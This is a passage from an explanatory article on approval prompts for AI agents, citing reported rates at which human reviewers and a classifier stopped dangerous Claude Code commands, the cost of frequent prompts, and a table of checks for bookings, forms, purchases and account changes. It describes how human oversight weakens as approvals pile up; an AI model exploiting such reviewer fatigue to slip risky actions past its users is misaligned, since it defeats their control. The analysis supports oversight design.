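Anthropic apparently did this with dangerous commands, although the details are second-hand. According to the software company Hyrax, the testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while an automatic classifier stopped 89%. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. Users may reject some plans because they have changed their minds, but the contrast suggests that people pay more attention to one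 substantial question than to a small one that follows dozens of others.

The 13.6% figure is probably too pessimistic for a single hotel booking, because a hotel's price and dates are probably easier to judge than a program's command, and a booking should need one or two approvals rather than 50. The figure is more relevant to an employee who approves 200 bookings in an afternoon.

### Who pays for fewer questions?

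Frequent approval requests can defeat the purpose of using an agent. Futurism objected that having to confirm Operator's important actions "throws a wrench into the premise" of an agent acting for the user. One participant in Zhou and colleagues' first study said that if they had to check every step, they would rather do the task themselves. Answering thirty prompts at five seconds each takes only two and a half minutes, but the user has to stay nearby for the whole run. If the agent asks for approval to book a hotel room while the user is in a meeting, the room may sell out before the user answers.

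Rarely asking for approval saves time but creates a different problem, because someone has to bear the harm from the agent's errors. Google, for example, holds users responsible for unexpected purchases by its agent. Errors can also harm people who never had a chance to refuse, such as a patient whose medical document is sent to the wrong address. Frequent prompts don't fully solve this, since a developer can point to the user's click on "Allow" even if the prompt was unreadable.

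The cost calculation supports asking the user for approval rarely, but always before an expensive or irreversible step. Suppose 10% of bookings are about to go wrong, each error would cost $100, and reading the approval screen takes 30 seconds, or $0.25 of the user's time. The approval pays for itself if the user catches one in 40 of those errors. For a routine click, suppose 1% go wrong, at a cost of $2 each. A five-second prompt costs about $0.04, which is more than the $0.02 it would save even if the user caught every mistake.

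These figures include only the losses the user counts. For messages, private data and anything else that could harm another person, the agent should ask even if the user would happily skip the question. Many users seem to want a distinction like this. In *Options, Not Clicks*, 14 of 16 participants said they would let the model decide when to ask, but only for low-stakes tasks.

### A first check for each kind of task

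For most everyday tasks, it is reasonable to approve the commit step and then check the result quickly. The approval catches wrong terms while they can still be changed for free, and the later check can reveal a missing or duplicate booking. The table gives a first check for four common kinds of task and the signs that the user should look further.

| Task | First check | Signs that more is needed |
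|---|---|---|
| Booking | Read the dates, cancellation terms and total before approving, then open the bookings list | The status is "pending", the page timed out, or there are two entries |
| Form | Read every filled-in field before approving, then save the confirmation or a copy | The agent filled in something the user never supplied, or no confirmation arrives |
| Purchase | Read the items, address and total before approving, then open the order list | The card alert shows a different amount, or a second order email arrives |
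| Account change | Reload the settings page and read the changed field and the ones next to it | Another field has changed, or the service sends an email about a change the user didn't request |
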